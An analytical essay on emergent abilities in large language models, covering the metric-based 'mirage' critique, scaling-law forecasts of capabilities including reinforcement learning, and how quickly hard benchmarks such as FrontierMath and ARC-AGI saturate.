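Schaeffer and colleagues first rescored GPT-3's arithmetic, using the four model sizes that OpenAI then offered to the public, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The tasks were multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. When they required an exact match, scores on the longer answers rose suddenly, as in the earlier work. When they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, which counts the tokens that must be added, deleted or replaced to reach the right answer, the models improved gradually. They also generated more test problems and found that even the small models sometimes got whole answers right, at rates above chance.

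This is good evidence that the smaller models had been improving all along. It is weaker evidence that anyone could have predicted the improvement, since the curve had only four points and the last model was 26 times the size of the one before.

GPT-3's published scores also imply a gain that would be smaller with partial credit but still large. On three-digit subtraction, accuracy rose from under 10% to 94.2% between the two largest models. If a typical answer has three digits and the errors are independent, accuracy per digit must have risen from under 46% to 98%. GPT-3 can also write several digits as one token, in which case the length of the answer explains less of the jump.

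The assumption of independent errors is false, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. A model may get most of the digits wrong when it misinterprets a problem and all of them right when it doesn't. When errors cluster this way, whole answers are right more often than *p*ᴸ implies. The formula explains the general shape of the curves, but it is not reliable for calculating a particular model's score.

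Schaeffer and colleagues next examined BIG-Bench as a whole. Jumps caused by the models should appear under any reasonable metric, while jumps caused by the scoring should cluster under particular metrics. They calculated an emergence score, which compares the overall change in performance with the typical step between neighbouring models. At most 5 of the 39 metrics produced high emergence scores. They also checked a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei had compiled by hand, and more than 92% of the cases came from two metrics, exact string match and multiple choice grade. The first gives credit only for a perfect answer. The second gives full credit if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option, and none otherwise.

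The 92% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often BIG-Bench tasks use those two metrics. If most tasks use them, most of the sudden gains would appear under them whatever the cause.

A better test is to change only the metric. "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" did this for LaMDA, whose outputs were public. On tasks where LaMDA's score had jumped under the multiple choice grade metric, the jumps disappeared when the paper instead used the Brier score, which measures the squared error in the probabilities a model gives to the options.

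"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also points out that some jumps may be flukes. It counts at least 220 tasks in BIG-Bench, about 40 metrics per task and about 10 model families. It puts the number of combinations at about a million, but those figures multiply to only about 88,000. Even so, anyone who searches that many curves for a sudden rise should expect to find some by luck.

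In the last test, they deliberately produced jumps in image models, where researchers had not reported emergent abilities. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when they counted only reconstructions with an error below a chosen cut-off, an ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear abruptly. In another experiment, models' accuracy at classifying handwritten characters rose steadily, but a jump appeared when the researchers gave credit only for classifying every character in a group correctly.

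These experiments show that a harsh metric is enough to make smooth progress look like a jump. They can't show how many of the published jumps in language models arose that way. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that the cases reported so far were probably a mirage, but wrote that they were not claiming that large language models cannot display emergent abilities.

### When the whole answer has to be right

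People who use a model often need the whole answer to be correct. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and a program with one wrong character may not run. For these users, exact match measures the ability they care about, and token edit distance measures progress towards it.

The same is true of some dangerous uses. An attack on a computer network may need every one of twenty steps to work, so a slight improvement could turn a system that usually manages nineteen from nearly harmless into a serious threat. Longer tasks make this worse. An answer of 100 tokens is wholly right 0.6% of the time when *p* is 0.95, 37% of the time when it is 0.99, and 90% of the time when it is 0.999. A system that can notice and correct its own mistakes will do better than these figures. So even if the mirage explanation is right about the cause, a system can still become useful or dangerous quickly.

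A developer worried about a dangerous task can apply this explanation by measuring success on each step as well as on the whole task. On a ten-step task, a model that gets 80% of steps right completes all ten only 11% of the time, but the step-by-step score would already show that it was close to doing the task reliably.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if it jumps under an all-or-nothing metric but rises smoothly under a finer one. This is partly a question of how to define "emergent". Forecasting when a model will pass an exam requires predicting its result on the exam's own metric, while a graded metric is better for judging whether a model has suddenly acquired a new way of solving problems.

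Wei and colleagues had considered the metric explanation a year before the mirage paper. They accepted that exact match could make gradual gains look sudden, but thought this could be only part of the explanation, since many of their examples were classification tasks, which don't require a long answer. They also rescored three tasks with metrics that give partial credit for overlap with the correct text, and the jumps remained.

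That check is weaker than it looks, because a metric can give partial credit and still penalize errors heavily. Schaeffer and colleagues simulated one widely used overlap metric, ROUGE-L-Sum, and found that it fell sharply when the error rate per token rose from 5% to 10%.

Wei and colleagues also measured loss on six of the BIG-Bench tasks. It improved steadily in small models whose ordinary scores were still close to chance, as the mirage explanation predicts. But on the three tasks that required a written answer, the loss curve had what they called an "elbow", where loss began to improve faster at the same point that the ordinary score began to rise sharply.

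### Upturns that survive a graded metric

A smooth curve can mislead too, because the quantity plotted may improve for reasons that have little to do with the ability. On three multiple-choice tasks, Wei and colleagues found that as models grew, the loss fell for both the correct and the incorrect options. The models were giving less extreme probabilities without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The two curves separated only beyond a certain model size, and accuracy then rose substantially.

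In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) plotted scores against pre-training loss, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the text it learns from, instead of against model size. They trained more than 30 models, ranging from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, from scratch on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 datasets. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size.

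On eight of the datasets, which included tests of reading comprehension and common sense, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, the models stayed at chance level until their loss fell to about 2.2. These four were MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of a set of mathematical word problems.

To test whether the metric caused the upturn, Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval using the probability each model gave to the correct option. The upturn still appeared at a pre-training loss of 2.2.

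The Brier score was harder to interpret because it had also been improving before the threshold. Du and colleagues explain that this needn't mean the models were learning to answer the questions. On a four-option test where each letter is correct equally often, a model that always puts all its probability on option A gets an average Brier score of 1.5 (lower is better). A model that gives every option 25% gets 0.75, though it has learned no more about the questions than the first. In their experiment, no model beat 0.75 until its loss had fallen to the threshold.

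They suspect that the same thing happened with LaMDA. They infer from how low some of the Brier scores were that the mirage paper divided them by the number of options. If so, only the largest LaMDA model did better than guessing on the four tasks the paper plotted, and the apparently steady progress would mostly reflect small models becoming less overconfident. The division is a guess, so confirming it would require the original LaMDA outputs.

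Du and colleagues found that scores began to climb gradually once the loss fell below 2.2. Their result supports the idea that an ability can be absent and later present under a graded metric, but gives little support to the idea that it appears instantly. The evidence is also narrow, because they applied graded metrics to only two of the four datasets, both of them multiple-choice exams. The 2.2 threshold is specific to their training text and their way of dividing it into tokens, so nobody can use it to infer what another company's model can do from that model's loss.

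Later work on small models is broadly consistent with theirs. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) describes models that learned to recall a sequence from earlier in their input and continue it. Larger models learned each skill after fewer training examples, but models of different sizes learned it at about the same loss, roughly 0.065 for one skill and a little over 0.1 for another. The smallest model was an exception in one version of the test.

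*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt shifts that occurred together in several continuous measures, including word length and changes in vocabulary. An all-or-nothing metric can't have caused these shifts. But word length in a small model is weak evidence about how arithmetic or coding ability develops in a large one.

Another explanation is that many of the sudden gains have a common source. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) discusses whether in-context learning, of which few-shot learning is one form, underlies many apparently separate abilities. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that some of these abilities can be broken down into memory, knowledge of language, and working out the task from examples. If this is right, one improvement in few-shot learning could cause sudden gains on dozens of benchmarks at around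 the same scale. A forecaster who failed to predict any of those gains might have made one mistake rather than dozens, so a long list of emergent abilities would be much weaker evidence of poor forecasting than its length suggests.

Loss can also improve smoothly while a model's answers change in distinct stages. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) asked GPT-3 models of different sizes who the first and second presidents of the United States were. The loss on the correct answer improved smoothly with size. The smallest models gave no significant probability to the right name. Larger models identified the question as being about a president but favoured George Washington for both answers. Only even larger models distinguished the two questions. The loss alone would not have shown the stage at which the models became able to answer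 correctly.

### Sharpness and unpredictability

Schaeffer and colleagues identify two properties in the usual idea of an emergent ability, sharpness and unpredictability. Sharpness describes the shape of a curve, in which performance rises steeply over a small range of scale. Unpredictability depends on whether people could have worked out beforehand, from smaller models, when the rise would come and how far it would go.

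A developer who knew how *p* changed with model size, and how long the answers were, could forecast a steep climb in exact-match scores before it happened. A gradual rise can still surprise people, because nobody was measuring it or because they expected it to stop. Gwern Branwen's surprise at GPT-3 was partly of this kind.

The evidence against sudden gains is fairly strong. Many of the 2022 curves had wide gaps between models, most used all-or-nothing scoring, and the best-documented upturn under a graded metric is a bend followed by a gradual climb. Sudden gains could still occur in particular cases, but this evidence makes the published jumps a poor basis for expecting them in general.

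The evidence against unpredictability is much weaker. Finding a smooth metric after a jump doesn't show that anyone could have forecast the jump. To forecast it, someone would have had to choose the right test and metric in advance, obtain detailed outputs from the smaller models, extrapolate the smooth curve, and convert the result back into the score that people cared about. Outsiders often couldn't get the detailed outputs. Schaeffer and colleagues could rescore only GPT-3 and LaMDA, because the other companies had not released their models or outputs.

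The conversion is also very sensitive to small errors. Suppose a forecaster expects *p* to be 0.95 in the next model but could be wrong by 0.03 in either direction. The predicted success rate then ranges from 43% to 82% for a ten-token answer, and from 0.02% to 13% for a 100-token answer, a more than five-hundredfold difference. A forecaster with an excellent model of loss could therefore still have almost no idea whether the next system can do the task.

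Thresholds in loss create a different problem. Before their models reached a loss of 2.2, Du and colleagues would have seen only a flat line on MMLU, both in accuracy and in the probability of the correct option. They found the threshold by training models past it. Afterwards, they hypothesized that some datasets had a threshold because those tasks were harder. They also warned that larger models might not reveal any new thresholds, so forecasters can't use their method to estimate how many more to expect.

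Researchers who study the inner workings of models are looking for earlier signs of sudden gains. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys work on internal changes that precede such gains and on using the study of training to forecast how models will behave. If such signs prove reliable, researchers could detect changes inside a model while its score is still flat. *From Approximation to Emergence* considers a claim of emergence stronger when it holds across different metrics, prompts and subsets of the data, and when there is evidence of an underlying mechanism. The MMLU upturn holds under a change of metric, but nobody in this debate has yet explained why it came where it did.

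The critique therefore weakens the argument from surprise mainly by undercutting the claim that dangerous abilities are likely to appear suddenly. It does much less to defend the forecasts. People who relied on published benchmark scores were still wrong about what larger models would do. A smooth curve would have helped them only if someone had drawn it, extended it and correctly converted it into benchmark scores before the larger model existed.

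## Prediction experiments: forecasting an ability before the model is trained

Several teams have tried to forecast a model's abilities before training it, or to work out why such forecasts fail. They start from *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), which says that developers can predict a model's overall loss but not its specific abilities. The paper compares this to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than conditions on a particular day. Any one task is a tiny part of what a model learns, so even a large improvement on it barely changes the overall loss. If three-digit sums made up one token in every 100,000, and a model's loss on them fell from 3 to 0.1, its overall loss would fall by only about 0.00003.

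One example from Ganguli and colleagues is a family of Google models that wrote short programs. Their success rate barely changed while the models grew a hundredfold, then rose from 6% to 13% when the size roughly doubled, from 68 to 138 billion parameters. Ganguli and colleagues argued that companies are confident enough to pay for larger models because loss is predictable, even though they can't tell from the loss what those models will be able to do. But the paper's examples of abrupt gains came from earlier papers, and don't show whether a serious attempt to forecast the gains would have failed.

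### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an attempt to predict GPT-4's final loss from much smaller models. The developers trained a series of small models in the same way as GPT-4 and fitted the curve *L* = *aC*ᵇ + *c* to their results, where *L* is the loss, *C* is the training compute, and *c* is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes. Each small model used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The developers made their prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results, and tested it on internal code kept out of the training data. GPT-4's final loss was very close to the curve, although the report shows this only in a chart and gives no numerical error.

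OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's performance on a subset of HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, using models trained with at most one thousandth of its compute. They found that the logarithm of the success rate on each problem, averaged across problems, followed a power law, and they extrapolated that average rather than the score itself. The logarithm helps because it distinguishes a model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts from one that solves it once in a hundred, although both would almost always fail on a single try.

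OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. Its report plots the results for one group, where the prediction was very accurate. It describes the predictions for the other five as almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

This method works only for abilities that small models already have in a weak form. The developers could include a problem only if every small model they used solved it at least once in many attempts. The method would not work for the MMLU upturn that Du and colleagues found, where weaker models showed no sign of the ability.

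Another test in the report, Hindsight Neglect, measures whether a model can judge a bet by its odds when luck made the result misleading. Larger models had done worse on it than smaller ones, but GPT-4 did much better. A forecast that extended the earlier trend would have got the direction of the change wrong.

An accurate forecast of loss is also little help in predicting many of the results that people noticed. GPT-4 scored in the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, while GPT-3.5 had scored in the bottom 10%. No formula in OpenAI's report connects loss to an exam mark. Outsiders could not have repeated even the successful predictions, because OpenAI withheld the model's size, training compute and data. A result that OpenAI expected could therefore still surprise everyone else.

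### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024), researchers traced how the link to compute weakens on multiple-choice tests. Computing a score takes four steps:

1. Take the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct option, out of everything it could write next.
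2. Turn that logarithm back into a probability.
3. Divide by the total probability of all the listed options, which gives the correct option's share.
4. Mark the question right if the correct option has the largest share, and wrong otherwise.

For each question, the team calculated the correlation between training compute and the result of each step, using five families of models and about a dozen benchmarks. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, about 90% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 at the first step. Converting logarithms into probabilities did not change the ranking of the models, so that share stayed the same. After the division in step 3, only about 40% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75, and right-or-wrong marking reduced the correlations further.

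The division does the damage because it brings in the wrong options. A larger model often gives more probability to all the listed options, since it has learned what sort of answer fits the question. In this invented example, the larger model gives the correct option five times as much probability as the smaller model does, and gets the question wrong:

| | Correct option | Most tempting wrong option | Other two options, each | Correct option's share | Result |
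|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 2% | 1% | 1% | 40% | Right |
| Larger model | 10% | 15% | 5% | 29% | Wrong |

On a question with four options, a model is certain to answer correctly if it gives the correct option more than 50% of the probability, and certain to answer incorrectly if it gives that option less than 25%. Between those limits, the result depends on how the model divides the rest among the wrong options. A model that gives the correct option 40% is right if the other three get 20% each, but wrong if one of them gets the whole 60%.

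These shifts don't cancel out over a long test, because moving probability from one wrong option to another may or may not change whether the answer is marked correct, depending on how close each option was to being the model's top choice. A forecaster would have to predict the probability of every wrong option on every question. Schaeffer and colleagues found that probabilities for right and wrong options tend to rise together, which could help a forecaster. But among questions where the correct option had the same probability, the probability of the wrong options varied by several orders of magnitude. The team left open whether anyone could extrapolate the wrong options' probabilities accurately.

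Using the Brier score, which had smoothed out LaMDA's jumps, did not restore the link to compute either. So a metric can make progress look gradual without making it much easier to predict. But the experiment only tested models with up to 13 billion parameters, and the explanation doesn't apply to tests that ask for a written program or a number, because they have no list of wrong options.

### Predicting an ability from models that lack it

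OpenAI's method needed small models that sometimes succeeded. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tried the harder case, in which every available model still performs at chance. They fine-tuned the models, or trained them further, on examples of the task. This let weaker models rise above chance, and more examples let still weaker models do so. The team varied the number of examples, traced how this changed the point at which models start to beat chance, and then extrapolated to the few examples in an ordinary prompt.

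They described the score as *A* × max(*E* − *L*, 0) + *B*. *L* is the model's loss, *B* is roughly the score from guessing, *E* is the loss at which scores start to rise, and *A* sets how fast they rise as the loss falls further. The team then modelled *E* as *k*(log *D*)ᵅ + *C*, where *D* is the number of fine-tuning examples and *k*, α and *C* are constants fitted to the results.

Snell and colleagues used saved versions of a model with 3 billion parameters to predict when larger models in the same series, with 7 and 13 billion, would begin to improve on four tests. All four predictions were within 0.1 nats (the usual unit of loss) of the true turning point. The researchers then removed the stronger versions of the small model to find out how early the method could have worked. They could predict the turning point 4.3 times ahead in training compute on MMLU and 3.9 times on school mathematics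 problems, but only 2.3 times on judging grammar and 1.9 times on common-sense questions.

Those are short distances compared with the nearly fourteenfold step between the two largest GPT-3 models. Snell and colleagues contrasted their results with the GPT-4 report, whose predictions covered a thousandfold range but applied to problems that small models could already sometimes solve. The larger models also existed before the team made its predictions, and the team compared several versions of its formula on the same four tests, so the reported errors may make the method look more accurate than it is.

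An error of 0.1 nats also matters more as models grow, because each further reduction in loss takes more compute. The team tried its method on APPS, a hard programming benchmark on which the best LLaMA 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16% of the problems. They predicted that a LLaMA 2 model would start to improve at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They estimated that the loss of a 325-billion model would be only about 0.15 nats lower than that of the 70-billion model, so an error of 0.1 nats would be most of the difference between them. Testing this forecast would require training a larger LLaMA 2 model on the same data.

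Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, recorded their predictions before the models that would test them came out. They compared 77 public models from 21 families and found that scores on standard benchmarks mostly rise and fall together. A single measure of general ability accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in scores, and three measures accounted for about 97%. Within each family, these measures rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute. They then fitted an S-shaped curve relating the measures to the score on a harder task.

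They fitted the curves to weaker models and tested them on stronger ones, using four tasks from Wei and colleagues' list of emergent abilities. For word unscrambling and questions in Persian, they used 47 models to fit the curves and 30 to test them. For two arithmetic tasks, too many of those 47 models already had near-perfect scores, so the team cut the fitting group's limit on training compute to a quarter of its original value. The curves were accurate, and much better than predictions from compute alone. The team published the fitted curves in May 2024 and by September had tested them on 20 newer models, including the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. The predictions were still good, although the strongest models used to fit the curves had needed no more training compute than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

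This is good evidence that the four abilities followed a pattern, but weaker evidence that anyone could have predicted them before training, because the curves use a model's scores on other benchmarks, which aren't available until the model exists. A developer who wanted an earlier forecast would first have to predict those scores from compute, and the final forecast would combine the errors from both steps.

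Ruan and colleagues also extended the method to tool-using agents and to extra computation at answer time, which most older scaling laws did not cover. They used weaker models to accurately predict how GPT-4 and Claude 2 would do on one collection of agent tasks, and how GPT-4 would do on another. Programming scores were especially useful for these predictions. They also predicted how much stronger models would gain on school mathematics from writing out their reasoning, and from sampling five lines of reasoning and combining the answers. The agent result depends on only two strong models, and the mathematics result used models not yet trained to reason or follow instructions. Neither result is much evidence about systems trained to reason at length.

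### Results since 2025

Later work on ordinary benchmarks makes the 2024 results look less general. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier scaling experiment and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, scores worsened, changed direction, jumped, showed no trend or varied too much for a reliable fit.

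Small changes in the experiment could also change the pattern. On CoQA, a question-answering task, models trained on one collection of text looked better than models trained on another, but the order reversed when the team measured loss on computer code instead of web text. Of the ten tasks that appeared in two experiments, three had clearly different trends. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in one experiment and followed a clean curve in the other.

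Lourie and colleagues counted a task as predictable only if its scores came close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, so the 39% figure is not the share of abilities that are predictable in principle. They classed steep S-shaped curves as irregular, though Ruan's team had predicted several of those. Lourie and colleagues also acknowledged that better techniques might remove some of the difficulty.

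Later work by Nicholas Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) supports that possibility for loss. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, they fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and tested them on a model of 268 million. The result depended mostly on how hard they searched for good hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training, such as how far each step adjusts the model. When they tried 4 combinations of settings at each size, no trend was visible. With 16 they still could not estimate one reliably, and with 64 the trend was clear but imprecise. They needed 256 to get an accurate law.

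Small models need this search because few settings work well for them. About 8% of randomly chosen settings brought a 4-million-parameter model close to its best loss, compared with 28% for a 134-million-parameter model. A team that tries only a handful of settings can therefore mistake irregularities caused by its own experiments for erratic progress.

Ganguli's contrast still holds after this result, because the team was predicting loss. To get from loss to abilities, they relied on a pattern that Du and colleagues had also found: models with equal loss have equal abilities if their training data are the same. That rule is useful for comparing designs, but forecasters can't use it to tell what a model will be able to do at a loss that no model has reached. The team also found that small errors compound when a forecaster extrapolates to larger models, even with thorough tuning.

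### Reinforcement learning

Much of the recent improvement in AI systems has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes its successful approaches more likely. The older laws related ability to loss in predicting text, so they did not cover it. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of GPU time looking for a law that did. They modelled the success rate after compute *C* as

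*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*ₘ/*C*)ᴮ),

where *R*₀ is the starting success rate, *A* is the ceiling, *C*ₘ is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and *B* controls how steeply the curve rises.

For a model with 8 billion parameters, the researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training and extrapolated to 100,000. For a larger model, they extrapolated from 16,000 GPU-hours to 45,000. In both cases, the measured success rate on held-out mathematics problems closely followed the prediction. So the results of reinforcement learning can be predictable, at least up to two or three times the compute already used and when the training method is stable.

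Other teams have reported similar distances. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) fits a law for mathematical reasoning to models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and extends it to one of 72 billion. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that predictions for mathematics and for average scores were highly reliable up to twice the compute, but that predictions for coding and planning varied more. This fits the weather comparison, in which averages are easier to forecast than individual cases.

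A doubling is a weak test, because curves with very different ceilings can look alike early on. The table compares two invented curves of the kind Khatri and colleagues used. Both start from zero with *B* = 1. One has a ceiling of 60% and reaches half of it at 10 units of compute. The other has a ceiling of 90% and reaches half of it at 16 units.

| Compute | Success rate with a 60% ceiling | Success rate with a 90% ceiling |
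|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | 5.3% |
| 2 | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 17% | 18% |
| 100 | 55% | 78% |

A forecaster with data up to 2 units who predicted the result at 4 would be nearly right with either curve, but at 100 units the wrong curve would be off by 23 points. A similar problem arises with real data in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, where an S-shaped curve and a straight line in the logarithm of compute both fit the observed results almost perfectly, even though the S-shaped curve levels off and the line keeps rising.

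Developers often increase compute by much more than a factor of two from one model to the next. According to Khatri and colleagues, OpenAI used more than ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning on o3 as on o1, its previous reasoning model. The published tests do not show that a forecaster could have predicted reliably across an increase that large.

### Changes of method and questions nobody asked

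All these forecasts assume that the next model will come from roughly the same recipe as the last. Khatri's team found that the ceiling depends on the recipe. When they used more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer, the estimated ceiling rose from 52% to 61%. Even a perfect fit to the earlier curve would have underestimated what the improved method could achieve. Some methods also did better than others with little compute but worse with more.

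This limit applies to the speed-up at Anthropic, which METR did not attribute to training compute. A forecaster who applied an unchanged scaling law to Anthropic's compute would probably have missed the speed-up. Predicting it would have required forecasting how quickly researchers, with help from AI, would find better methods.

Researchers can also only forecast an ability they have thought to ask about. Ganguli and colleagues point out that an ability can remain unknown even after training, until somebody happens to ask for it. They found that larger language models were better at acting as simple recommendation systems, a use that researchers did not usually study. The makers of the game AI Dungeon adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, and players found ways to make it discuss any subject, which a curve for role-playing ability would not have revealed.

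Some capability surprises come from a lack of effort or access. A developer who samples thousands of answers from small models, tunes them carefully and tracks a graded measure can foresee gains that look sudden to someone reading published scores. The GPT-4 coding prediction is the clearest case. Even with greater effort, forecasters cannot yet reliably predict when an ability will appear if every existing model is far below the threshold, or what a new training method will achieve. Such surprises are evidence about the systems and the state of the science as well as about the forecaster.

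The second step of the argument from surprise, that people have poor models of AI progress, therefore depends on which people are meant. An outsider's failed forecast may only show that a company kept its small-scale results private. A failed forecast by the developer would be stronger evidence. In 2023 OpenAI said it planned to register predictions for a range of abilities before large training runs and hoped others would do the same. A public record of such predictions, including the failures, would show how often the people with the best information are surprised.

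## Benchmark histories: how fast hard tests were saturated

Published benchmark scores give outsiders a dated record of progress. The tests in the table were designed to stay hard for a long time, using either research-level mathematics or puzzles that people could solve but models almost always failed. Even so, the best scores rose from near zero to most of the available marks in six to sixteen months.

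| Test | Early best score | Score in September 2026 | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics) | 6.25%, July 2025 | 97.6%, on a corrected set | 14 months |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract visual puzzles) | 3.0%, May 2025 | 95.0%, OpenAI's own figure | 16 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 (puzzle games without instructions) | 0.50%, March 2026 | 62.7%, with the standard software | about 6 months |

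The latest FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3 scores come from GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Older tests such as MATH and MMLU had already been saturated. According to Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years.

Tier 4 scores rose unevenly. When Epoch announced the test, the best model apparently solved three of its 48 private problems, based on the 6.25% score listed in *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*, a small Manifold prediction market. GPT-5 Pro, released in October 2025, solved six, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38% in March 2026. Six months later Astra scored 97.6% (rounded to 98% in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*), which means it missed one of the 41 private problems in the corrected set.

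Scores have risen more slowly on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-written questions on many academic subjects. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra came last on this exam in OpenAI's own comparison of models, while the same tables showed near-perfect scores on other tests.

### Why a high score can overstate the change

In June 2026 Epoch AI released an update that addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath's original problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, reports that Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 problems in Tier 4 and removed 7, and that all scores rose afterwards.

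A wrong answer key lowers scores by marking correct solutions as failures. If no model could get credit for any of the 19 faulty problems, the highest possible score on the old Tier 4 was 62%. GPT-5 Pro's 13% was then about 20% of the available marks, and GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% was about 61%. The rise from GPT-5.4 Pro to Astra shrinks from 60 points to about 36. This correction is rough, because some faulty problems may still have accepted the right answer.

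The same faults may have misled people about what models could do. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, a researcher pooled many runs of GPT-5 and other models, which together solved 57% of the problems. He guessed that this share would stay below 70% no matter how many runs were added. But only about 58% of the original problems were sound, so faulty problems may explain part of the models' apparent limit. The similarity between 57% and 58% could be a coincidence.

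Programming benchmarks have similar defects. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, which measure how well models fix problems in real software, and found faulty tests in both.

The software around a model also affects its score. In ARC-AGI-3, a model has to work out a game's rules and goal by playing it. A program called a harness passes the game to the model, returns its moves, and controls what it can remember between them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two main results for Astra, published on the same day:

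- With the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, Astra scored 62.7%.
- With a harness that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, it scored 99.9%.

With the second harness, Astra scored 96.7% even when the testers set its reasoning effort to "none". That was far above its best score with the standard harness, where it had reasoned at maximum effort.

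Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the standard harness, and admits that TNW had made the same mistake. The fair comparison is Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%.

Sol also benefits from better software. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a harness that retains reasoning and condenses conversations, much like the one behind Astra's 99.9%. If the tripling applied to Sol's 7.8%, it would have scored about 23%, so the leap to Astra is large with either harness. But Sol could already do much more in July than its official score suggested, and without this check, people might have credited all of the later gain to the new model.

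Test questions can also leak into training data, so that a model reproduces a memorised answer instead of working it out. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, but according to noze, it scored 39% on a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. The new items may be harder, so the difference doesn't measure memorisation alone.

Access to the answers can't explain most of Astra's FrontierMath score. OpenAI funded the benchmark and had access to 28 of the original 48 private Tier 4 problems and their solutions, but Astra missed only one problem in total, so it must have solved nearly all the problems Epoch AI had held back. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of the held-back ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

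### Why new tests fall quickly

A benchmark is most useful to its designers if today's best models fail it, since that leaves room to measure improvement. Humanity's Last Exam, for example, includes only candidate questions that leading models failed. Early scores on such a test are low partly because of this selection.

Selecting questions that a model fails can make it appear to improve even if it hasn't changed. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly on any attempt, and the benchmark's designer discards every question it gets right. About 700 questions remain, all of which the model failed. If the designer tests the same model again, it will get about 210 of them right, so its score will rise from zero to 30% by chance.

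A low starting score would matter less if scores then rose in a straight line. They usually follow an S-curve, because no model can score below 0% or above 100%. Epoch AI models a benchmark score as

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*))),

where *C* is the model's general capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the steepness of the curve. When *C* equals *D*, the model scores 50%. Far below that point, a large gain in capability barely changes the score. Near it, the same gain can add tens of points.

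As with the score thresholds in scaling experiments, the curve is steeper when the questions are alike. A wider mix of questions covers more levels of ability, but *A benchmark is a sensor* points out that this leaves fewer questions at each level and makes the results noisier. A test that separates today's leading models well is therefore likely to become useless soon after they improve.

Epoch's data show the pattern on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of practice problems for an American school mathematics competition. The table's index is Epoch's measure of general capability.

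| Model | Release | Index | Score on the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.7 | 1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | 7% |
| o1 | December 2024 | 140.8 | 73% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 87% |

Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, test scores rose about six percentage points for each one-point rise in the index, compared with about one and a half before and after that period. The S-curve explains only part of the 2024 jump in scores, because the index also rose unusually fast that year.

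### A pooled measure of progress

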